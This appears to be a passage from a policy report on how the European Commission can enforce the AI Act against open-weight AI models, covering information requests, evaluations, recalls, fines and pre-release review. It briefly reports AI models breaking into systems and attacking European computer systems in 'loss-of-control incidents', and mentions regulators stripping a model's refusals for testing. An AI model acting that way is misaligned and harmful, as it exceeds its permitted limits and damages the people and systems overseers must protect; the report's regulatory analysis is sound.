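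Open weights make it easier for a regulator to test a model. Testers of a closed model depend on the access the company gives them, but the Commission can remove an open-weight model's refusals itself and measure what the model can do without them, even if the developer never answers its letters. However, these tests can start only after the weights are released, and they cannot establish how much compute the developer used or what it did before release. The Commission has also not used them for enforcement so far. A Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the Joint Research Centre's study.

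### Why local use complicates strict enforcement

If the Commission concluded that Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro without assessing its risks, and ordered the company to withdraw it from the EU, a manufacturer in Stuttgart that already ran the model could technically keep running it. But the manufacturer would lose easy access to corrected versions, and it might hesitate to build more on a model that the Commission had rejected. Moonshot would lose some European business, but much of the harm would fall on European companies that chose the model to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

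Strict enforcement could also lead developers to exclude the EU from their licences, as Meta did with its multimodal Llama models. European companies that follow these licences would then have to choose between weaker open models and closed American ones. This gives the Commission a reason to start with questions and tests, even where it has the power to do more.

Demand also gives the EU some leverage. Models this large rarely run on desktop computers. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, and a compressed version needs four. Many customers are large companies or use a hosting service, and such customers have legal departments. Siemens, for example, can require a risk assessment from Alibaba as a condition of doing business, whether or not Alibaba replies to EU regulators. This pressure works only on developers that want European contracts, and it doesn't affect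 people who download a model anonymously.

### Do the rules burden cooperative developers most?

A company that ignores the AI Office avoids all the work a signatory takes on, unless the Commission pursues it. The fear that the rules weigh most heavily on companies that cooperate is therefore reasonable, and events in 2026 lend it some support. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, had not satisfied the AI Office.

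But the break-ins by their models would have attracted attention whether or not they had signed, and neither case concerned published weights.

Mistral is a better test for open-weight developers, and its experience does not fit the complaint well. Signing did not stop it from releasing Large 4 about three weeks after the preview, with a known cyber risk and safeguards still to come. There are no public figures for what compliance cost it. Nor is there evidence that the rules explain its lost customers or its lower scores. Price and performance could explain a good deal: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher on Artificial Analysis' index and costs $0.60 per task there, against $2.06 for Large 4. (GLM-5.3 scores the same as DeepSeek's model and costs $5.01, so Chinese models are not always the cheap option.)

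The burden would become much more unequal if a signatory had to withhold a model under the Code while a non-signatory published a better one. No such case is publicly known. For now, a stronger Chinese release may reduce a signatory's obligations. For example, if K3.1 Pro counts as a systemic-risk model, the Code's security exemption already covers any weaker Mistral model.

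## The Commission's enforcement powers and their use since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, require the developer to change or withdraw it, and impose fines. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act set out these powers, roughly in order of severity. By early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to demand information.

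All four powers apply to providers, which makes it much easier for the Commission to find out what an open-weight model can do than to take it off the market.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request.

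The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not answer such a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine only if it still does not reply.

The Commission depends on this power to learn what it cannot learn from a model's weights, such as what the developer tested before uploading them. It can use the power even if the open-source exemption applies.

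### Evaluating a model

The Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board first. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, when the Commission requests access, it must state its purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal.

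A developer that does not answer the Commission's letters therefore helps to meet the first condition for an evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the access the Commission can require when it evaluates a model. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to the model through an API, or for access to its source code, weights or hosting infrastructure. It can demand the same access as the provider's employees, and it can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

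These provisions matter most for closed models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a three-month wait for access. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. For an open-weight model, the Commission would need the developer's help only with unreleased versions, internal test results and the filters on the developer's own API.

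The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the model's provider or the provider's competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Open weights ease this shortage a little, because researchers can gain experience with a model without its developer's permission.

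### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures from a provider, but it can fine a provider that does not carry them out. As adopted in 2024, the article lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
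- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The first item does not mention Article 55, which may be an oversight. This omission makes a formal evaluation the Commission's clearest route to requiring better safeguards. If EU scientists download an open-weight model and find it dangerous in an ordinary study, the Commission would probably have to consult the Board and evaluate the model under Article 92 before it could rely on the second item. The third item is the most severe, but it does not require an evaluation. The Commission need only find the measure necessary and appropriate.

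Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can act without a hearing if the matter is urgent. A provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding a breach. An open-weight developer might, for example, commit to testing its next model against fine-tuning attacks or to hosting it for some months before publishing the weights.

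Recall is the hardest of these measures to apply to open weights. The Act defines it only for AI systems, as a measure that aims to get the system returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. A developer can't do any of this to other people's copies. The Commission could reasonably expect the developer to stop distributing the model in the EU, warn users and ask other sites to remove it, but could hardly fine the developer for failing to recall copies it doesn't control.

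A model's licence can make a recall even less effective. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers models such as Meta's Glimmer, is expressly irrevocable, so anyone who has a copy keeps the right under copyright law to use it and pass it on. Someone in the EU could upload the model again after a recall without becoming its provider.

### Stopping a model quickly

The implementing regulation adds a faster procedure. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find a prima facie breach, meaning one that the evidence points to at first sight.

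This could be important for developers that host a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its API for about eleven days before releasing the weights, and Mistral's preview of Large 4 lasted about three weeks. The usual response period of ten working days is longer than Moonshot's preview. The Commission could use an interim order to act before the weights were published, provided that it already had evidence of a breach. After publication, the same order could stop only the official distribution.

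A developer might challenge the order in court. The Commission based the implementing regulation on two provisions of the Act, which authorise it to set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A developer could argue that a power to keep a model off the market goes beyond both provisions. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only provides for urgent cases. No court has ruled on this.

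### Repositories, hosts and companies using the model

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 cover only providers, so the Commission cannot act directly against most of the people who hold or distribute a published model.

| Who has the model | Can the Commission use its model powers against them? | Other ways to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Yes | Through its EU representative, if it has one |
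| A repository such as Hugging Face | No, if it only stores the files | A request to remove them, or possibly the EU's law on online platforms |
| A cloud company that rents out access | No, if it has not developed the model | Its contract with the developer |
| A company that builds the model into a product | No, unless it also counts as the model's provider | National authorities, or the AI Office for some products |
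| A company that runs a copy internally | No, unless it also counts as the model's provider | National authorities, if its use falls under the rules on AI systems |

Repositories may cooperate without an order. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to deal with notices of illegal content, a term it defines broadly. An authority could argue that a model the Commission has withdrawn is illegal content, but this argument is untested.

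The Act offers a more established way to deal with products built on a withdrawn model. If a recruiting tool built on such a model is unsafe or breaks the rules for high-risk systems, a national authority can take action against the tool. The authority would have to handle each product separately, and it could not take action against someone who runs the model privately for a purpose the Act does not regulate.

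### Fines and how to collect them

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion.

The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access for an evaluation or did not carry out required measures. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. This seems to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all of these breaches. The lower figures appear in Article 99, which covers misleading information about AI systems.

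Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the file. Only the provider's outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted documents. Supporting documents in a non-EU language, such as Chinese, need a translation into an EU language. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

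The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. A request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of a case restarts the five years, but the total is normally limited to ten. A developer that published weights without a risk assessment could argue that the breach happened on the day of the upload. The Commission could answer that the breach continues because the duty to assess risks lasts throughout the model's lifecycle. The same argument would matter for a model published in July 2026, such as Kimi K3, because Article 101 did not yet apply then.

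Collecting a fine from a developer with no establishment in the EU could be difficult. Under the EU treaties, national authorities enforce the Commission's fines within the EU, but courts elsewhere generally do not collect another government's penalties. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to enforce a fine once the decision is final. That period restarts whenever the Commission, or a member state at its request, takes a step to collect, but this does not solve the problem of collecting outside the EU.

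The Commission would therefore need to find assets in the EU, such as a bank account or money that European customers owe the developer. An EU representative can receive the Commission's letters, but Article 101 does not make the representative liable for the fine. A developer that gives away its weights and has no European customers could simply refuse to pay. One that also sells API access in Europe has more to lose, because the Commission could restrict that business too.

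### What the amending regulation changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, changed who supervises some products built on AI models but left the enforcement powers over the models themselves, and the date those powers start, unchanged. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties that accumulate until a company complies.

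The AI Office could therefore use the new powers against Meta's own chatbot, but it cannot inspect Meta's premises merely because Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. If a German company builds a product on those weights, the German authorities normally supervise it.

A draft of 12 October has the same limits. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft sets rules on access to evidence and time limits for fines in cases about AI systems. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the text by the end of the year. The draft would not change the time limits for models, which the July implementing regulation already sets.

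### The first requests

The first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, included additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office seemed to expect companies to have used the previous year to classify their models, prepare their documents and appoint a representative.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them. The safety questions concerned how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

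More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They included developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier indicated the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office.

It isn't publicly known whether any company received a request about an open-weight model. Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In October, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). So many companies were asked about copyright that some of them very likely publish weights. Chinese developers that had not been in touch with the Office are plausible examples.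 But this is an inference, and it does not show that any open-weight developer had to answer the Article 55 questions.

OpenAI also publishes some open weights, but the request it received in October concerned the summer's security incidents, not gpt-oss. Those incidents may lead to the first formal cases. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, required measures or a fine for any model developer.

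### Who does the work

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had 140 staff, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ENISA also helps with cybersecurity. A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but 40 people is a small number if tens of models pass the systemic-risk threshold. The Office's new responsibility for AI systems adds to the staff's work.

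The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 experts serving two-year terms. The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise it on testing and evaluation, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's press release. According to 高, the Commission has opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on models, as well as a tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for open-weight models, because an employee may know whether the company tested a model before uploading it, which nobody can tell from the weights.

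### Dialogue first or faster action

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a company's practices and clears up questions. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the Office has indicated that it will use its formal powers if these talks don't resolve its concerns. There is a good argument for this approach with open-weight models, because talks before release can still change a developer's plans, while a fine comes after the weights are public. A small office can also hold many talks in the time one contested case would take. And because the law has gaps, such as the uncertain scope of the research exemption, there is a real risk that the Office would lose an early case in court.

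Regnier has nevertheless tried to show that the Commission is willing to go further. On 11 September he told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

Critics want the Commission to act on such statements. In their November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain also asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the letter, Uuk reports. Christoph, writing before the powers took effect, did not object to dialogue itself but warned that if it produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the AI Office wanted to avoid confrontation.

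The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act gives some support to both sides. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and Christoph thinks such early cases led other platforms to take the rules more seriously. But none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year, and the Commission did not fine X until December 2025, two years after the case began. If a case about an open-weight model took as long, the developer would probably have published several newer models before it ended.

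The critics' argument is strongest for developers that do not answer the AI Office, because dialogue with them achieves nothing. The Commission could evaluate their published models without waiting for a reply. It would have to consult the AI Board and use some of its limited staff time. The evaluation would then give it the formal findings that Article 93 requires before it can demand better safeguards.

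## How close the rules come to pre-release review

Most of the Commission's clear powers begin when a developer releases a model. For open weights, that is also when the developer loses control of the model. Pre-release review would come earlier: a public authority would examine the model, and could refuse it, before release. Such a regime has five elements, and a law can contain some of them without the others:

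- The developer must assess the model's risks before release.
- It must send the authority a document about the model before release.
- It must then wait for a set period.
- The authority must give a decision, and release without its approval is unlawful.
- The authority can stop a release.

### The five tests

The rules require an assessment before release. Article 55(1) gives no date, but under recital 114 of the Act, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to finish the full assessment by then (Measure 1.2). A provider that has not signed the code could dispute the timing, because a recital creates no duty of its own, but its case would be weak. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from placing a model on the market, and a provider that first examined its weights after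 uploading them could do very little about those risks.

The AI Office also receives documents before release, but the one it would need most, the Model Report on the dangers of a particular model, is not due until release. Article 52(1) requires a notification, usually months ahead, which shows that a large model is coming but not what it will be able to do. Signatories also send their Safety and Security Framework, which covers the company's models in general. A signatory's earlier Model Reports help a little, because Measure 7.3 requires each one to outline how the company's next models may differ in capabilities and what new safeguards the company plans.

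Neither the Act nor the Code contains a waiting period. The closest rule, in Measure 1.1, requires a signatory to have confirmed its Framework at least two weeks before release. The two weeks run from the signatory's own approval of the document, not from the day the AI Office receives it. A signatory with a Framework from an earlier model may have met this condition before it starts training the new one.

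No authority has to approve the release either. Under Measure 4.2, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must state in its Framework whether governments have any influence on that decision, and it may answer that they have none. The Commission decides whether to accept a provider's arguments against classification, but that decision does not concern release, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. The AI Office also judges whether a signatory is acting in good faith when it wants to send its Model Report late. If the Office thinks the signatory is not, the report is due on the day of release, but the release can still go ahead.

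The European Commission cannot give a provider lasting clearance. Under Article 6 of its implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case against a provider if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

Article 93(1)(c) of the Act lets the Commission stop a model by restricting its availability, and Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets it act urgently. The Commission doesn't have to use these powers, and a developer that hears nothing can release its model. It is less clear whether the powers cover a model not yet on the market.

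### Can the Commission act before a model is on the market?

The day after the Commission's powers took effect, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Neither Article 92 nor Article 93 explicitly states such a rule.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and Article 93 lets the Commission ask "providers" to restrict "the making available on the market" of a model. Neither article specifies whether the model must already be on the market. Whether these powers apply before release therefore depends on who counts as a provider and what counts as a general-purpose model.

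On a narrow reading, the definitions exclude unreleased models. Article 2(1)(a), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. Combined with the exemption for research and development before release, this would mean a company with an unreleased model is not a provider, so the Commission would have nobody to enforce the rules against.

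The Act uses "provider" even for companies that have not yet released a model. Article 52 requires a provider to give notice once it knows that its model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative before it places the model on the market. If a company became a provider only on release, neither duty could apply when it was due. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a model can pose such a risk before anyone uses it. The European Commission applies the systemic-risk duties from the moment a model meets the condition for classification, which can happen during training.

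The case for acting early is stronger for some of the Commission's powers than for others. Requests for information are the easiest to justify, because the Commission must be able to check whether a company was required to notify it.

An evaluation before release is harder to justify. If Article 55 requires a developer to do the assessment only because it later releases the model, the developer cannot have breached that duty before release, and an evaluation to check compliance would be premature. The Commission should instead rely on Article 92(1)(b), which lets it investigate systemic risks without suspecting a breach.

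It is least clear whether the Commission can order a provider not to release a model. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation mentions "preventing" a model from being made available on the market, which suggests a power to block its first release. However, the Act uses almost the same words to define the withdrawal of an AI system already in the supply chain, so the wording fits both situations. An implementing regulation also cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does.

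Article 5(3) also requires a prima facie infringement. If a company announces that it will upload a very large model on Friday but has never notified the Commission, it has probably broken Article 52 already. The Commission could then act if it also had evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage. A company that has notified the Commission and sent its Framework has arguably not infringed anything yet, even if its tests look thin.

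The text therefore arguably gives the Commission power over a model before it is placed on the market, but the wording is unclear and no court has ruled on the question. The Commission's power is much clearer if the developer already offers the model in the EU in another way, such as through an API. The model is then on the market, so all the powers apply even though the weights are still private. Andrš argues that even a model the developer never releases to the public may fall under the Act.

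Stan's report is therefore right about a developer that hosts its model in the EU before publishing the weights. If nobody outside the company has used the model, the report treats an open question as settled. In both cases, the Commission may examine the model but does not have to.

### A calendar for one release

Suppose a company outside the EU has signed the Code and wants to publish the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. It uses 16,384 H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed:

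(5 × 10^25) ÷ (16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 88 days

The calendar uses dates in 2027 and assumes that the company notifies the Commission on the last permitted day.

| Date | What the developer does | What reaches the AI Office | What the authorities could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Approves the training plan and estimates the compute | Nothing | Talk informally, if the developer has approached them |
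| 25 January | Notifies the Commission, Art. 52(1) | The estimate, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the method behind it | Request information, Art. 91; offer a structured dialogue |
| 1 February | Starts the main training run | Nothing | The same |
| About 18 February | Passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing | The same; in the Commission's view, the systemic-risk duties now apply |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm its Framework, Measure 1.1 | Nothing yet | The same |
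| 1 March | Last day to send the Framework, Measure 1.4 | The Framework | Question the risk tiers, but not approve or reject them |
| About 30 April | Finishes the main run | Nothing | The same |
| May to August | Fine-tunes the model and carries out the full assessment, with outside evaluators | Nothing scheduled | Request test results; arguably evaluate the model, Art. 92 |
| 6 September | Finds the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 | Nothing scheduled | Arguably issue an urgent order, Art. 5(3) of the implementing regulation |
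| 14 September | Last day to appoint an EU representative, Art. 54 | The mandate, on request | The same |
| 15 September | Uploads the weights and publishes the training summary | The Model Report, or an interim report without delay | Use every power; download the model and test it |
| 6 October | Last day for a late Model Report, Measure 7.7 | The full report | Check the evidence against the company's reasons |
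| 15 October | Monitors the model | Nothing routine | Evaluate, require measures or begin a case, but not retrieve copies |

The developer can lawfully upload the weights on 15 September without a reply from the AI Office. By then it needs a completed assessment that finds the risks acceptable, a Framework at least two weeks old, a representative in the EU, and the Model Report or the grounds for sending it late. If the Office has asked questions, the developer must answer them by the deadline, but it does not have to wait for the Office to read the answers before uploading.

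The company's decision on 6 September leaves only six full working days before the upload. Under the ordinary procedure, the Commission would have to give the company at least ten working days to respond before restricting the model. The Commission could therefore finish in time only if it had started earlier or the matter was urgent. It might not know that it was short of time, because neither the notification nor the Framework has to include a release date.

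After the upload, the next routine document might not be due until 15 March 2028, when the Code requires an updated Model Report if the model is still one of the company's most capable. If a serious incident occurred, the company would have to report it much sooner.

If the company had not signed the Code, the January notification would be the only document certain to reach the AI Office before the upload. The company would still have to assess the risks, but the Office would have to ask for the results. For eight months, the Office might know only the model's estimated compute and how the company calculated it.

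Hosting the model first would change this considerably. If the company finishes its assessment early and offers the model to European customers through an API from 18 August, the model will be on the market four weeks before anyone can download it. The Model Report is due on 18 August, and even a late one must arrive by 8 September. The AI Office would therefore have the full evidence at least a week before the upload, and the Commission would have all its powers while the company could still change its plans. But no rule requires the company to host the model first, and the Code mentions it only as one possible safeguard.

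### Medicines and high-risk AI systems

EU medicines law is a true authorisation regime, in which no company may market a medicine without permission. For most new medicines, the company sends evidence of quality, safety and efficacy to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's scientific committee has up to 210 days to assess it, excluding pauses while the company answers questions. The Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation. The burden of proof is on the company, and silence from the authorities does not count as permission.

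If the imagined developer had to follow this procedure and applied on 6 September 2027, the committee could take almost seven months, until 3 April 2028, even without pauses. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, so a delay that long could leave a model badly outdated by the time its developer could publish it.

One argument for controlling model weights more strictly than medicines is that their release cannot be reversed. If a medicine turns out to be dangerous, the authorities can suspend sales, pharmacies can return their stock and doctors can stop prescribing it. A developer cannot recall downloaded weights. But medicines regulators can rely on clinical trials, which test a product for a stated use in a defined group of patients. Tests of a general-purpose model have to cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, and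 experts have not agreed on what result should count as a pass. A regulator that refused to allow a model's release would therefore often have weaker evidence than one that refused to authorise a medicine.

The AI Act requires a form of pre-release review for high-risk AI systems, but not for models. Under Article 43, providers must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before placing it on the market. Providers do this themselves for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, must use an outside organisation called a notified body if no harmonised standards exist or the provider has not applied them in full. Some AI in products such as medical devices also needs outside assessment under the laws for those products.

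Notified bodies are usually private organisations that a member state has approved for the task, so their review is not quite government review. The one exception is for biometric systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, which the Act requires a public supervisory authority to examine before release in place of a notified body.

These rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, as Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova note.

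The table compares the regimes. The column for biometric systems covers only those that need an outside assessment.

| Test | Systemic-risk model, Act alone | Systemic-risk model, Code signatory | Biometric system | New medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Yes, on the best reading of Art. 55 | Yes, Measure 1.2 | Yes, Art. 43 | Yes |
| Document sent before release | Notification of compute only, Art. 52(1) | Also the Framework; the Model Report by release | Full file, to the notified body | Full application |
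| Waiting period | No | No | Until the body issues a certificate | Until the decision |
| Required decision | No | No | Yes, normally by the notified body | Yes, by the Commission |
| Power to stop a release | Arguable before market placement, clear afterwards | The same | Yes, by refusing the certificate | Yes, by refusing authorisation |

A company selling a face recognition system may therefore need an outsider's approval, while a company publishing the weights of a far more capable general-purpose model does not. This is partly because a biometric system has a stated purpose, so a notified body can check it against fixed requirements. But lawmakers also knew how to require outside approval and did not require it for general-purpose models.

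### Self-assessment, practical gate or too weak?

These rules set up self-assessment with later supervision. The developer tests its own model and decides whether to release it, and the authority can intervene afterwards if the developer's reasons for releasing it were bad. There is a good case for this design. The developer knows the model best and can study it for months, while the AI Office had only 40 people working on AI safety when its powers took effect. Official approval would also give the developer a defence if the model later caused harm.

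AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the Act powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of massive fines or even bans. This too describes self-assessment backed by sanctions. The Code helps make later supervision practical by requiring signatories to be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their risk assessment, and to keep detailed records of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

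The main facts in favour of this reading are that the rules set no waiting period and require no decision. It also fits the Commission's record, since until early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information.

The rules arguably act as a gate in practice. Nobody can recall released weights, so the assessment before release is the last check that can still prevent the harm. Measure 4.2 bars a signatory from releasing a model unless the company has found the risk acceptable, using criteria it has already sent to the AI Office. If the company relaxes those criteria shortly before a release, Measures 1.3 and 1.4 require it to explain the change and send the new version to the Office within five business days of confirming it.

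On this view, it matters less that no official approves the release. A company that uploads weights after finding the risk unacceptable immediately breaks its commitments and cannot undo the breach. Its lawyers may be stricter than an authority would be. The requirement to use outside evaluators also means that, with some exceptions, people outside the company know what the tests found.

The text of Measure 4.2 and the permanence of an upload both support this reading. Mistral's release of Large 4 is evidence against it, since the company published the weights after finding a cybersecurity risk and before it had finished strengthening the safeguards. Mistral may have had good reasons for judging that risk acceptable, but the measure did not visibly delay or prevent the release. Stronger evidence for the reading would be a company withholding its weights because its model had failed the assessment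 under the Code, but no such case is publicly known. The reading is also much weaker for developers that have not signed the Code, since they have not committed to Measure 4.2 and Article 55 does not expressly ban release.

Critics who find the rules too weak object that both descriptions depend on what developers report about themselves. In a November 2026 open letter, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They describe a "seismic shift" in systemic risk that year, as new models became dangerously good at cyberattacks and some attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. If a company understates its compute or reports only weak attempts to draw out its model's abilities, the danger can be missed even when every later step looks correct.

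Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Even two honest companies could choose differently and report results that are hard to compare. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. That would help the AI Office compare Model Reports, but not decide which choices were good enough.

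Several facts support the critics. Providers choose their own risk tiers and outside evaluators, and the AI Office cannot work out a model's training compute from its weights. Non-signatories have no scheduled report to send after the first notification. Open weights address part of the complaint, because independent researchers can repeat many of a developer's tests and expose a misleading assessment. However, they can do so only after the release that the assessment was supposed to inform.

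Governments have shown some interest in going further. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Such teams could see a model long before release, but they would only be observers unless they could block its release.

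The open letter itself does not go as far as calling for licensing, at least in Uuk's summary. It calls for full enforcement, the capacity to check companies' claims, and EU support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Its signatories could therefore accept developers assessing their own models, provided someone else can verify the results.

A change to the Code could add a waiting period for signatories. If Measure 7.7 required the full Model Report 20 business days before release, the imagined developer would have to send it by 18 August instead of 15 September. The AI Office would then have four weeks to read it, ask questions and warn the company. But lawmakers would have to amend the Act to make it unlawful to release a model without the Commission's approval.
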